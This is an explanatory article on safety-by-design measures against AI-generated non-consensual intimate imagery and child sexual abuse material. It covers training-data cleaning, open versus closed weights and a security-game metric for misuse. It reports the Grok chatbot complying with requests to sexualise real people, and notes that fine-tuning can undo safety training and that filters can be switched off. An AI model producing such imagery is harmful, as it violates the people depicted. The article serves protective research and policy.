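# Safety by design for generative AI: protecting women and children from image abuse and harmful chatbots

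## What safety by design means and which harms it addresses

Safety by design means that a developer works out how a product could hurt people and builds in protections before release, then maintains them for as long as the product is in use. Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video after training on very large collections of examples. For these systems, safety by design covers the choice of training data, the structure and training of the model, testing before launch, and the default settings. It is usually contrasted with reactive moderation, which means finding and removing harmful material, or banning the people responsible, after someone has made or reported the material.

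Suppose a university student uploads a photo of a woman in his class to a nudification tool, which is software that makes a clothed person in a picture appear undressed. He posts the result in a group chat. Under reactive moderation, nothing happens until somebody reports the picture. A moderator then removes it, and the company may suspend his account. The woman can also use StopNCII.org, a free service that computes a hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) on her device and sends only the hash to participating companies, which use it to find and remove copies. By then, her classmates have seen the picture, and saved copies can still circulate on services that do not participate.

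Safety by design starts months earlier and involves different people. The developer of the underlying image model removes sexual imagery from the training data, so that the model renders nude bodies badly or not at all. The company running the editing service blocks requests to undress a real person, and its testers try to get such requests past the block before launch. App stores decline to list the tool. If any one of these measures works in this case, there is no picture to report. None of them works every time, so Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on AI and child sexual abuse, that preventive and reactive measures are both necessary.

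The live-streaming platform Twitch has tried both, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Technology, gendered violence and Safety by Design* (2024), a guide for industry. Twitch deliberately left image-sending out of its chats to stop people sharing intimate pictures there. This did not prevent other forms of image abuse. In January 2023 a streamer revealed on air that they were viewing deepfake pornography of women who streamed on the platform. Twitch then consulted victims' organisations and rewrote its rules, so that promoting, creating or sharing such material can bring an indefinite suspension on the first offence. The weakness of safety by design is that developers can only build in protection against misuse that someone has thought of.

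### From online platforms to generative AI

The phrase comes from Australia, where the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, launched Safety by Design in 2018 after consulting technology companies, advocacy groups, parents and young people. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant compares it to the campaign for seatbelts, because drivers now take for granted protections that carmakers once left out. The eSafety Commissioner's *Safety by Design* asks companies to anticipate, detect and eliminate online harms before they occur, "rather than retrofitting safeguards after an issue has occurred". Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, makes the same distinction in regulatory terms, between *ex ante* design and *ex post* repair.

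The eSafety Commissioner's early notice *Safety by design* listed four principles, one of them respect for user identity. Three survived the consultation:

- Service provider responsibility: the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user, so the company assesses risks in advance and engineers out potential misuse.
- User empowerment and autonomy: people get tools to manage their own safety, and the strictest privacy and safety settings apply by default.
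- Transparency and accountability: companies publish how they enforce their rules and whether their safety features work.

These principles developed around social media, where the person at risk usually has an account, and some fit image generators better than others. The woman in the example never signed up to the nudification tool, so no setting, block button or default on it could have helped her. The closest she could come to empowerment would be to treat her photographs before posting them so that editing software fails on them. Researchers have built such treatments, but Kale and colleagues cite evidence that simple image processing can defeat them. Protection against image abuse therefore depends mostly on the first principle.

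The eSafety Commissioner applied the framework to generative AI in a position statement in August 2023. That month, the regulator received its first reports of students using the technology to make sexually explicit content, according to its *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works on technology against child sexual abuse, set out a more detailed scheme in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). It wrote the paper with the organisation All Tech Is Human and contributors from companies including Amazon's cloud division, Stability AI and the model-hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai. Rebecca Portnoff, who led the work at Thorn, credited the Australian regulator with establishing the framework. In an interview for Marketplace's *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids* (2024), she said Thorn's contribution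 was to add specificity.

Thorn sorts 23 recommended measures into three stages of a model's life. "Develop" covers research and training, and includes sourcing data responsibly, removing abuse images from it, stress-testing the model, and marking its outputs so that investigators can tell where they came from. "Deploy" covers release, and includes assessing the model before anyone gets access to it, checking what users type and what the model returns, and giving users a way to report problems. "Maintain" covers everything afterwards, such as removing nudification services from search results and taking down models built specifically to produce abuse material. For each measure, Thorn also estimates how much difference it would make, who should act, and whether it applies to openly released models, closed ones or both.

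### The harms

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It long predates AI, but it used to require a real intimate photograph that the victim had shared or that someone had stolen or secretly taken. Nudification tools need only a clothed picture. Many of them are free, and the eSafety Commissioner's guide contrasts the near-zero cost to perpetrators with the "lingering and incalculable" harm to victims. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. The guide reports that about 99% of pornographic deepfakes depict women, but this figure comes from a 2023 report by the website Home Security Heroes, so it is better evidence of the direction of the imbalance than of its exact size.

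Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery showing sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Thorn's definition of AI-generated CSAM ranges from wholly synthetic pictures to existing photographs with generated elements added. Synthetic pictures can do harm even if no child was present when they were made, and the eSafety Commissioner's *Generative AI and child safety* (2025) calls the common objection that they harm nobody a dangerous misconception. Many of the pictures do involve real children: offenders sexualise ordinary photographs, and they train models on existing abuse images to produce new ones of the same victims. Even a picture of a wholly fictional child takes up investigators' time, because they must establish whether it shows somebody in need of rescue. Thorn adds that the material feeds demand and makes the sexual abuse of children seem normal. That claim is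 harder to establish than the burden on investigators because it concerns people's behaviour over time, but the other harms are enough to answer the objection.

Sexual extortion is the threat to distribute sexual material of someone unless they meet a demand, usually for money, more images or sexual acts. Generative AI widens the pool of possible victims here too, because a teenager who has never sent anyone an intimate picture can be threatened with a fake one, and the threat still works.

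A chatbot can hurt the person using it, whereas image abuse involves one person misusing a product to hurt another. Kale and colleagues mention chatbots that held sexual conversations in celebrity voices with children's accounts, and text that sexualises minors, though their paper is about images. The eSafety Commissioner's *Generative AI* explains that these systems imitate human conversation convincingly and tailor their replies to the individual, which makes manipulation easier. The harm can occur without anyone intending it, and the child may not recognise it as something to report, so waiting for reports is an especially poor strategy.

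The last of these harms is automated harassment. Coordinated abuse of women online, such as flooding a journalist's accounts with threats, used to take many people. With a text model, one person can produce large amounts of personalised abuse, along with false life stories designed to discredit the target. The eSafety Commissioner's guide treats this mainly as a potential extension of tactics that groups already use, and gives much firmer evidence for those tactics than for the automated form.

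### Why women and children appear together

The main reason is that undressing a photograph of a 30-year-old and undressing one of a 13-year-old take nearly the same technical ability, and offenders use the same openly available models for both. A developer who keeps nudity out of a model's training data therefore hampers both uses. The victims also overlap, since adolescent girls and young women face more gender-based abuse online than other women do. Thorn wrote its measures for child sexual abuse, but it lists non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults among the areas where similar misuse occurs and encourages readers to consider how far the measures apply to those areas.

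The law treats sexual images of children and adults very differently. If the woman in the opening example were 16, the student's picture would be CSAM, which most countries ban outright. For adults, the wrong is the lack of consent, which can't be seen in the image. The same nude picture may be lawful art, a commercial product or a violation of someone's privacy. A developer can therefore ban all sexual images of children, but for adults it must either find out whether the picture shows a real person who agreed to it or accept a broader ban that also blocks legitimate work.

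Testing also differs, because a company can check directly whether its model produces adult nudity, but in the United States it cannot lawfully try to generate CSAM to test its model. It generally may not hold or train on such images either. Hotlines that receive reports may hold the images but not generate new ones. According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement may legally do both, and it might lack the money or expertise to assess models. They conclude that child safety needs new technical methods. They also record the opposing view that existing methods would suffice if companies applied them more strongly and consistently, since data governance, filtering and adversarial testing are used for many other problems. The legal bar on testing is the best argument against that view, because companies cannot remove it by being more diligent. The opposing view is much stronger for adult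 NCII, where there is no such bar.

### How an image generator works

The image generators involved in this problem are mostly diffusion models. They are trained on a very large set of captioned images, often collected from the web. A neural network called the text encoder converts each caption into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software adds random noise, like the static on an old television, to each image, then passes the noisy image and the caption's numbers to a second network, which is trained to estimate the noise.

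What the denoising network estimates depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large model has billions. After each attempt the software shifts the weights slightly so as to shrink the error. In symbols, training reduces the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise, x_t the image at noise level t, c the encoded caption, θ the weights, and ε_θ the network's estimate.

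To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise. The network uses the user's prompt to estimate which part is noise, and the system subtracts some of that estimate and repeats the process until an image remains. Many systems work on a compressed version of the picture, then use a decoder to turn the result into pixels. Editing works the same way but starts from an existing photograph and regenerates part of it. A nudification tool therefore generates a body that is statistically plausible given its training data and joins it to a real person's face, rather than revealing the person's actual body.

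A model's abilities to depict nudity and to depict children are spread across its weights and entangled with other abilities, so a developer cannot simply delete one. Models can also combine concepts that appeared only separately in training, which is called concept fusion. A model may therefore be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none, provided the data included both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content.

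Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The model already represents bodies, faces and light, so it can learn a particular style, object or person from few examples, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that people can share separately. Illustrators and businesses use fine-tuning every day. Kale and colleagues report that offenders also fine-tune models on abuse material, using their own computers, and that makers of nudification apps adapt open models.

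### Open and closed weights

With a closed-weight model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and each request passes through a service the developer controls. The developer can inspect the prompt, check the image before delivering it, suspend an account, and fix a newly discovered weakness for all users at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them offline and change them. The developer sees no prompts and has no account to suspend, and releasing a safer version does not replace the copies people have already downloaded. The licence may forbid abuse, but the developer will rarely learn of a breach.

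Thorn uses a wider category, "broadly shared models", for any weights that circulate on the internet, whether or not the developer meant to release them. This category is more useful for safety because a developer has no more control over a leaked model than over a published one. Kale and colleagues state that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models optimised to make it, derive from open-source models.

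### Measures in the model and measures around it

Some protections alter the weights themselves, and others belong to the service that surrounds them. The difference shows when somebody copies the model.

| Measure | Stage in Thorn's scheme | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing abuse images and separating children from adult sexual content in the training data | Develop | In the weights | Stays, though fine-tuning can restore the ability |
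| Training the decoder to embed an invisible watermark | Develop | In the weights | Stays until someone alters or replaces the decoder |
| Checking prompts and outputs | Deploy | In the service | Lost |
| Reporting channels and account suspensions | Deploy | In the service | Lost |
| Removing nudification services from search results | Maintain | At other companies | Still works, but only makes the tools harder to find |

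Thorn's labels follow this logic. It recommends checking prompts and outputs only for closed systems, and recommends separating children from adult sexual content for open systems, whose developers cannot intervene later.

People disagree about how much of the table counts as safety by design. On a narrow reading, only changes to the model count, and filtering its outputs is just fast moderation. The eSafety Commissioner reads the term broadly and includes processes to "detect, surface, flag and remove" illegal content, provided the company plans them in advance with the aim of prevention. The broad reading is practical, because an output filter that stops a picture before delivery spares the victim. But it also lets a company claim the label for a model that is still fully capable of producing abusive content behind a weak filter. Some measures are hard to classify under either reading.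 A safety filter that ships with an open model looks like part of the product, but it is a separate piece of code that a user can switch off. Safety training changes the model's weights, but Kale and colleagues note that users of open models can easily reverse it.

How to release a model is therefore a design decision. If a model could generate CSAM and its developer cannot practically retrain or edit it, Thorn advises restricting it to "hosted-generation only", which means that people can use it only through the developer's service, where filters still operate, and the developer does not release the weights.

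## Stating what the model must not produce, and for whom

Thorn's advice to keep certain models hosted applies to any model that could generate CSAM, but it is hard to test whether a model could. An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt may produce no CSAM in fifty attempts and then produce it on the next. Thorn defines a safety assessment as a check against criteria chosen in advance, but the definition doesn't include a threshold. A testable requirement must specify which images count as failures and how hard it must be for a particular kind of misuser to get one.

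### The security game

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, wrote such a requirement by borrowing from cryptography, where researchers often define security as a game and ask how likely an attacker is to win it. Each round has four steps:

1. The misuser may adapt the model, for example by fine-tuning it. Leaving the model alone counts as an adaptation that changes nothing.
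2. The misuser picks a prompt, and the software draws the starting noise. With open weights, the misuser can pick the noise too.
3. The model generates an image.
4. Somebody labels the image, and the misuser wins if the labels match what he wanted.

Call the original model M, the adaptation T, the prompt p, the noise z, the labelling function L and the wanted labels l. The chance of winning with one query is then

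r = Pr[L(T(M)(p, z)) = l]

Besides whether the image is CSAM, the labels can cover other things a misuser may want, such as a photograph instead of a drawing, a child of a certain age, or a specific child's face. Each added demand lowers r or leaves it unchanged, so a model can be secure against one misuser but insecure against another who makes fewer demands.

If the queries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Queries to success, or Q, is the smallest n for which

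1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

A Q of 12 means that r is between about 22% and 24%. If r were lower, twelve attempts would not reach 95%, and if it were higher, eleven would be enough. When successes are rare, Q is close to 3/r, so a Q of one million means r is about three in a million.

Creţu and colleagues then convert queries into time. A model is secure against a given misuser if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, t₂ is the time it takes to generate and label one image, and t_max is a limit the developer chooses. They give 20 years as an example. Suppose each image takes five seconds. A Q of 12 then costs the misuser one minute, and a Q of one million costs about 58 days. To hold out for 20 years, the model would need a Q of about 126 million, which is one success in roughly 42 million attempts.

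Proving a rate that low takes many attempts. By the same formula, testers who see no success in n attempts can be 95% confident only that Q is at least about n. A developer who wants to claim a Q of one million needs about a million failed attempts, and these support the claim only for the prompting strategy the testers used. Nobody can try every prompt and every adaptation, so the requirement always has to name a misuser. Q also counts only the attempts needed to get the first picture. Someone who has found a prompt that works can reuse it, so the next hundred pictures may come much faster.

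### Which misuser to plan for

With a closed-weight model, the misuser usually can't adapt the model, so t₁ is zero and security depends on a very large Q. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and they have to include that service in the game. Time is also a weaker barrier than the formula implies, because misusers can open several accounts. A misuser using a hundred accounts in parallel would get through the 58 days of queries in about 14 hours.

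A large Q at release gives an open-weight model little protection, because a misuser can fine-tune the model until r is high and then query it offline indefinitely. Creţu and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should aim to bring t₁ itself close to the limit, so that restoring the ability takes about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Current models fall far short of this. The usual adaptation methods take less than an hour on a cheaply rented graphics processor, whereas the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, took tens of thousands of processor hours to train.

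The choice of t_max depends on how determined the misuser is. Creţu and colleagues argue that developers should assume people seeking CSAM are very determined, since they already break the law and may pool money for computing. Such a person may not mind waiting days for a result if that seems less risky than obtaining photographs of real abuse. Q is therefore better at showing that a defence is too weak than that it is strong enough.

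People who make intimate images of adults seem to be a more mixed group. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied Grok, a chatbot that users of the social platform X can call on in public replies. Out of about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok generated an image, they confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. These came from 839 users. Most appeared only once, but the 170 who appeared repeatedly accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for a fifth.

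A modest Q might deter many of the people who appeared once, but deterring the rest would take a much larger one. The study can't be used to work out how many people belong in each group. It drew on a sample of conversations, so some of the people who appeared once are probably regular users. It also counted only requests that succeeded, so nobody knows who would have kept trying after a refusal.

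Some people who misuse generative AI never use a mainstream model. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 nudification programs, many built on small open face-swapping models that independent programmers wrote for the purpose. The user supplies a photograph and no prompt, so keyword blocking and prompt testing don't apply. The makers of these tools want the output that a safety requirement would forbid. A requirement binds only developers who are willing to adopt it, and affects others only if they depend on those developers' models.

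### Forbidden content and missing consent

For children, the labelling function has to detect two things in an image, neither of them perfectly clear: a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues used images of a child wearing glasses as a legal substitute for CSAM. Their human raters still did not always agree on whether an image qualified, and sexual conduct is harder to define than wearing glasses.

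A developer can cover doubtful cases by writing a broad prohibition. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks images against written rules, includes a social media policy that blocks nudity, adult-style lingerie and suggestive settings in images of minors without exception. Its rule on adult nudity, by contrast, exempts classical art and medical material. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes sexual content involving minors the only category prohibited in every circumstance, including fiction. It still permits non-graphic discussion in sex education and in accounts of abuse, so a survivor can describe what happened to her.

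This approach fails for adults because L takes only an image as input, so it cannot check for consent. Ding and Suresh point out that child protection tools can use police databases of known abuse images. A comparable collection for adults is harder to build because someone would have to establish consent for each image.

Even reading the whole conversation doesn't settle whether the person in the picture consented. In the Grok study, 1,469 of the 1,526 requests referred to that person as somebody else, and the other 57 were phrased as if the user were that person. Fontana and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that most of the images were non-consensual, but not as conclusive, because a user can lie about being the person shown or have a friend's permission. OpenAI has the same difficulty with material that users supply for tasks such as translation. The *Model Spec* tells the model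 to assume that users have the rights to this material and leaves misuse to measures outside the model, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge.

Developers therefore need a substitute rule that they can test. A ban on nudity, the obvious choice, would block life drawing, medical illustration and pictures that consenting adults make of themselves, and would still miss a great deal of abuse. Only 42% of the confirmed Grok cases involved removing clothes or otherwise exposing more of the body, according to the software Fontana and colleagues used to sort the requests. More than half involved changing the person's outfit to a sexualised one, and a fifth involved changing the pose or camera angle. These categories overlap, and some of the other requests may also have produced nudity, so 42% is only a rough guide to what a nudity ban would catch.

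The wording of the rule determines which images it covers. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of this material, and that "intimate" and "explicit" give different scopes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites reporting that people have used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put photographed women into bikinis. Few people would call the result explicit, and the social media policy in *PolicyShiftGuard* lists swimwear as allowed, so a rule against explicit images would allow the picture even though the woman never agreed to it.

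A better substitute is to forbid any output that is more sexual than the uploaded photograph of a real person, whatever that person ends up wearing. This would stop people from sexualising their own photographs, but the 57 first-person requests suggest that few users of a public service want to, although private use may differ. The rule needn't mention women, though they would benefit most because about 81% of the people targeted on Grok appeared to be women or girls. It must cover everybody because a list of blocked celebrity names would leave out private individuals. They made up about 23% of targets, although the software that classified targets by role was right only about half the time.

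This rule is still hard to apply. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, their agreement scored about 0.73, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed over whether the person was real, whether the two pictures showed the same person, and whether the edit had made the image more intimate. The abuse was also often gradual, with each edit looking harmless by itself. The formula for Q applies only to independent attempts, so it doesn't describe a user who builds each picture on the last. The developer of an editing service therefore has to define failure over the whole conversation.

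### Whether to forbid all sexual output

A simpler policy is to forbid sexual output altogether. Developers can test for it lawfully, they don't have to judge consent, and a model that can't depict sex can't combine it with what it has learned about children. Victims' advocates also expect permissive products to lead to more abuse. Ding and colleagues report that these advocates are alarmed by the "spicy" and "erotica" modes that AI companies have begun adding to chatbots. When OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was exploring changes to its ban on sexual content, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the campaign group behind the *Rapid Assessment Report* (2024), objected that the company had only recently committed to Thorn's principles.

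To justify loosening the ban, OpenAI argued that adults have legitimate uses for such material. In Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, Joanna Jang, who helped write the first *Model Spec*, spoke of "creative cases in which content involving sexuality or nudity is important". She ruled out deepfakes. Artists have made a related complaint that companies advertise commercial video generators as simulators of the world but block nudity and sex. *World Simulator* (2026), an art project about these models, takes no side on whether they should include explicit material, but calls it ironic to celebrate a simulated human world without sex.

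*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites the general rule in the United States that the state can ban pornography only if it is obscene. It argues that banning even a sexual image of a real person faces legal obstacles, since the image does not assert that the person did what it shows and reveals nothing private that came from them. This free speech argument limits governments, but a company can still set stricter rules for its own product. The argument is also a weak account of the harm. Ding and Suresh describe damage to victims' health, reputation and finances from pictures openly labelled as fake, and cite a study of public attitudes in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make them seem less wrong.

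In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). Five months later the company shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors opposed it (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026).

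That reason concerns the chatbot's users, whereas the case against sexual deepfakes concerns the people pictured. A blanket ban treats the two alike, although an erotic story about invented adults violates nobody's likeness. The risk is that a child reads it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* lists exposing minors to age-inappropriate content among the prohibited uses of the company's services, so the same story can be acceptable for an adult but not for a child. To apply that rule, the developer needs to know the user's age, which, like consent, can't be determined from the output.

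The case for a full ban is weakest for hosted services, where the operator can see whether a user has uploaded a photograph and can apply a narrower rule. It is much stronger for open-weight image models, because they can depict anybody in any kind of image they can produce. A developer can follow Thorn's advice to separate children from adult sexual content by removing only the images of children. Creţu and colleagues studied this option because "child" is a narrower and clearer concept to filter. Even if the filtering worked perfectly, the model could still undress adult women. Removing the sexual content instead would protect women too, but it would also prevent the lawful uses that Jang described.

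## Removing abuse images and sexual content from training data

To remove either depictions of children or sexual content, a developer has to find the relevant pictures, usually among billions that nobody has looked at. It also has to remove any CSAM, because a model can learn to reproduce an abuse image and every new copy prolongs the harm to the child in it. Under Thorn's scheme, the developer first chooses its sources, then searches the data for abuse images, removes and reports them, and finally separates depictions of children from adult sexual content.

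### Choosing sources

The easiest way to keep abuse images out of a dataset is to avoid collecting them. Thorn advises developers to set their collection software to skip sites known for spreading such material, record how they check each dataset, and train the staff who do the checking. Blocklists cover only sites already identified, and abuse images also appear on ordinary social media. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that "if you hoover up a ton of the Internet" you will get child sexual abuse material, in a report carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

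A company that trains a model on its own product's output also risks including abuse images that the product generated. A blocklist of websites would not catch these images because they come from inside the company. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI, which makes Grok, uses abusive images from Grok as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

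### Finding known and unknown abuse images

Hash matching compares each file's fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of known abuse images. The lists come from hotlines that have assessed the images, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Kale and colleagues explain that AI developers are allowed to obtain these hashes, although they are generally not allowed to hold the images. A developer can therefore screen a dataset without anyone looking at the pictures.

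A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies exact copies of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so a resized copy escapes. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. The software flags a picture x if

d(h(x), h(k)) ≤ τ

for any known abuse image k, where h is the hash, d measures the difference between two hashes, and τ is a threshold. A low τ misses heavily altered copies. A high τ catches more of them, but it also flags innocent pictures that happen to have similar hashes.

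Hash matching can't find an abuse image that no hotline has assessed. To find those images, developers use classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples and then score new images. The developer chooses a cut-off and removes everything that scores above it. However, a CSAM classifier has to learn from CSAM, and Kale and colleagues say that direct access would require a partnership with a hotline or law enforcement. In certain cases, developers may instead train on embeddings (numerical summaries) of abuse images they detected on their own platforms.

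Embeddings also allow a nearest-neighbour search, in which software takes a confirmed abuse image and retrieves the pictures in the dataset with the most similar embeddings. These pictures may include other images of the same abuse.

### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with a caption. The German nonprofit LAION compiled it, and Stability AI helped pay for it, according to 404 Media. Developers use the links to download the pictures themselves. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on this dataset.

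According to Fortune (2023), a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in captions tipped off David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, in September 2023. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel searched LAION-5B using both kinds of hash, nearest-neighbour queries and classifiers, and outside organisations verified the new candidates. Gizmodo reported that PhotoDNA found 3,226 suspected instances. According to LAION, Thiel validated 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely CSAM, which is fewer than one in five million of the dataset's links.

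Such a small share can still matter, because a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears repeatedly in its training data. One round of Thiel's search produced 88 further PhotoDNA matches but only 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. Thorn advises anyone who finds abuse images in an existing dataset to notify its curators, but LAION says it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before Stanford published them. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the original with 16.2 million hashes from the British and Canadian hotlines and another list from Thiel.

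The number of matches varied greatly between these lists. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes matched 17 images and one web address, and the Canadian centre's 14 million matched 1,129 images. Thiel's list contained only 3,114 hashes but produced 1,714 matches, presumably because he had compiled it from LAION-5B. After accounting for overlaps, LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report.

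LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead. LAION-5B could contain more abuse images than that, because LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies unless those are listed separately, and no list covers images unknown to the hotlines.

LAION had also scored every image in the original dataset with a classifier that estimates how likely a picture is to be unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the matched abuse images scored above 0.99. The warning was therefore already in the data when LAION first published it, but so were high scores for millions of lawful pictures. For the new release, LAION offered researchers two versions:

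- The "research" version leaves out images that score above 0.95 and also have suspicious keywords in their captions. This removed about 65 million entries.
- The "research-safe" version also leaves out most sexual content, using a cut-off of 0.45. This removed about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original.

Removing so many lawful pictures has the side effect of hiding which links were illegal. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the entries that were removed. The comparison doesn't give people a directory of abuse material, because the few illegal links are mixed in with tens of millions of harmless ones.

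The new release does not remove old copies that people have kept, or change models already trained on them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it. LAION concluded that classifiers alone are too unreliable for data on this scale, and it urged other developers to obtain hash lists from hotlines.

### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

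Thiel scanned only LAION-5B, so Fortune warned that other public datasets might also contain abuse images. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a hotline, found some in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or harmful images of minors, including more than 120 that showed known victims. The centre did not search for material it had never seen before, so the true number may be higher.

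The pictures came from social media, image hosts and adult pornography sites, and the dataset had been available for download since 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. A developer who uses such a classifier to remove sexual content may therefore be relying on a tool trained on pictures of abused children. Taking the dataset offline doesn't change the classifiers already trained on it, so developers need to ask about the training data of their filters as well as their generators.

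### Amazon's million reports

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that scans of their training data had found possible child sexual abuse material, which they reported to NCMEC. Meta said it scans its data but did not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it also scans its data and has not reported any such material from it.

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web, removed 1,098,047 possible abuse images and videos before training, and reported them all to NCMEC. After people reviewed the reports, Amazon concluded that only 4,376 items were CSAM and that 99.60% were false positives. Amazon (2026) said in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that it had withdrawn the other 1,093,671 reports.

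The company had told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". Even so, its matching software rarely flagged an item wrongly. If "billions" means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most about one item in 1,800, and confirmed abuse images made up at most about one in 457,000. False alarms outnumbered confirmed images by 250 to one. Any test for something this rare will produce mostly false alarms unless its false positive rate is extremely low.

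Amazon's threshold was sensible for cleaning data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions barely affects a model and missing an abuse image is much worse. Using the same threshold for reporting was a serious mistake. NCMEC told a Stanford researcher that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC also said, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), that law enforcement could act on none of the reports from Amazon's AI division in 2025. The reports inflated the year's count of AI-related abuse material, although none of them concerned AI-generated images.

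A developer can delete pictures from its training data on weak suspicion but report them only after someone has confirmed that they show abuse. Amazon now has people check detections from the public web before it reports them, and it includes source addresses and files in its reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Without the source address, a hotline can't get the original taken down.

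Thorn explains that US federal law requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to report CSAM and preserve it. These companies must remove any such images from their training data but keep a secured copy as evidence. Other developers have no such duty and need their own policy, which Thorn tells them to write with legal advice.

### The strain on reviewers

Checking every report by hand spares investigators but exposes other people to the images. Kale and colleagues cite research that links this exposure to trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder, and list reducing the exposure among the open problems in building safer models. There are also far too few reviewers. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs a system called Project Arachnid that searches the web for abuse images, at one point had 32.8 million suspected images waiting for its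 staff to assess.

A loose threshold makes this worse, even though most of what it flags is harmless. At Amazon's 2025 rate, a reviewer would look through about 250 innocent pictures for each abuse image, without knowing when it will appear. Hash matching with a strict threshold needs the least human viewing, because hotline staff have already assessed the images on the list. Developers can use it to settle the clear cases, discard the doubtful ones, and ask people to look only at pictures they intend to report.

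### Choosing what else to remove

Removing every abuse image would not stop concept fusion between children and adult sexual content, but removing all pictures of people would. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers did this and then could not get it to depict anyone. Such a model would be useless for most of what people want from an image generator, so developers usually consider removing only children or only sexual content.

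Thorn specifies which option to choose only for de-aging models, which film studios use to make actors look younger. Their training data should contain no adult sexual content, because someone could otherwise use the models to turn pornography of adults into CSAM.

The choice of whether to remove all sexual content matters more for protecting women than for protecting children. Hash matching removes few non-consensual pictures of adults because they are much harder to list than CSAM, so a developer who wants to keep them out of the training data has to remove sexual content in general.

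### How well software finds children

To remove images of children from training data, a developer first has to decide which images count. Creţu and colleagues include any depiction of a person under 18, even paintings and pictures that show only part of a body. With a narrower definition, a model could still learn the shape of a child's body from sculptures and the look of skin from photographs of adults.

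They then tested more than 20 ways of automatically finding pictures of children. Some estimated ages from faces, or from faces and bodies. Others asked a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, whether a child was present. To check captions, they used keyword lists with up to 556 terms or a large language model. They also combined these methods, flagging a picture if either the image or the caption suggested a child.

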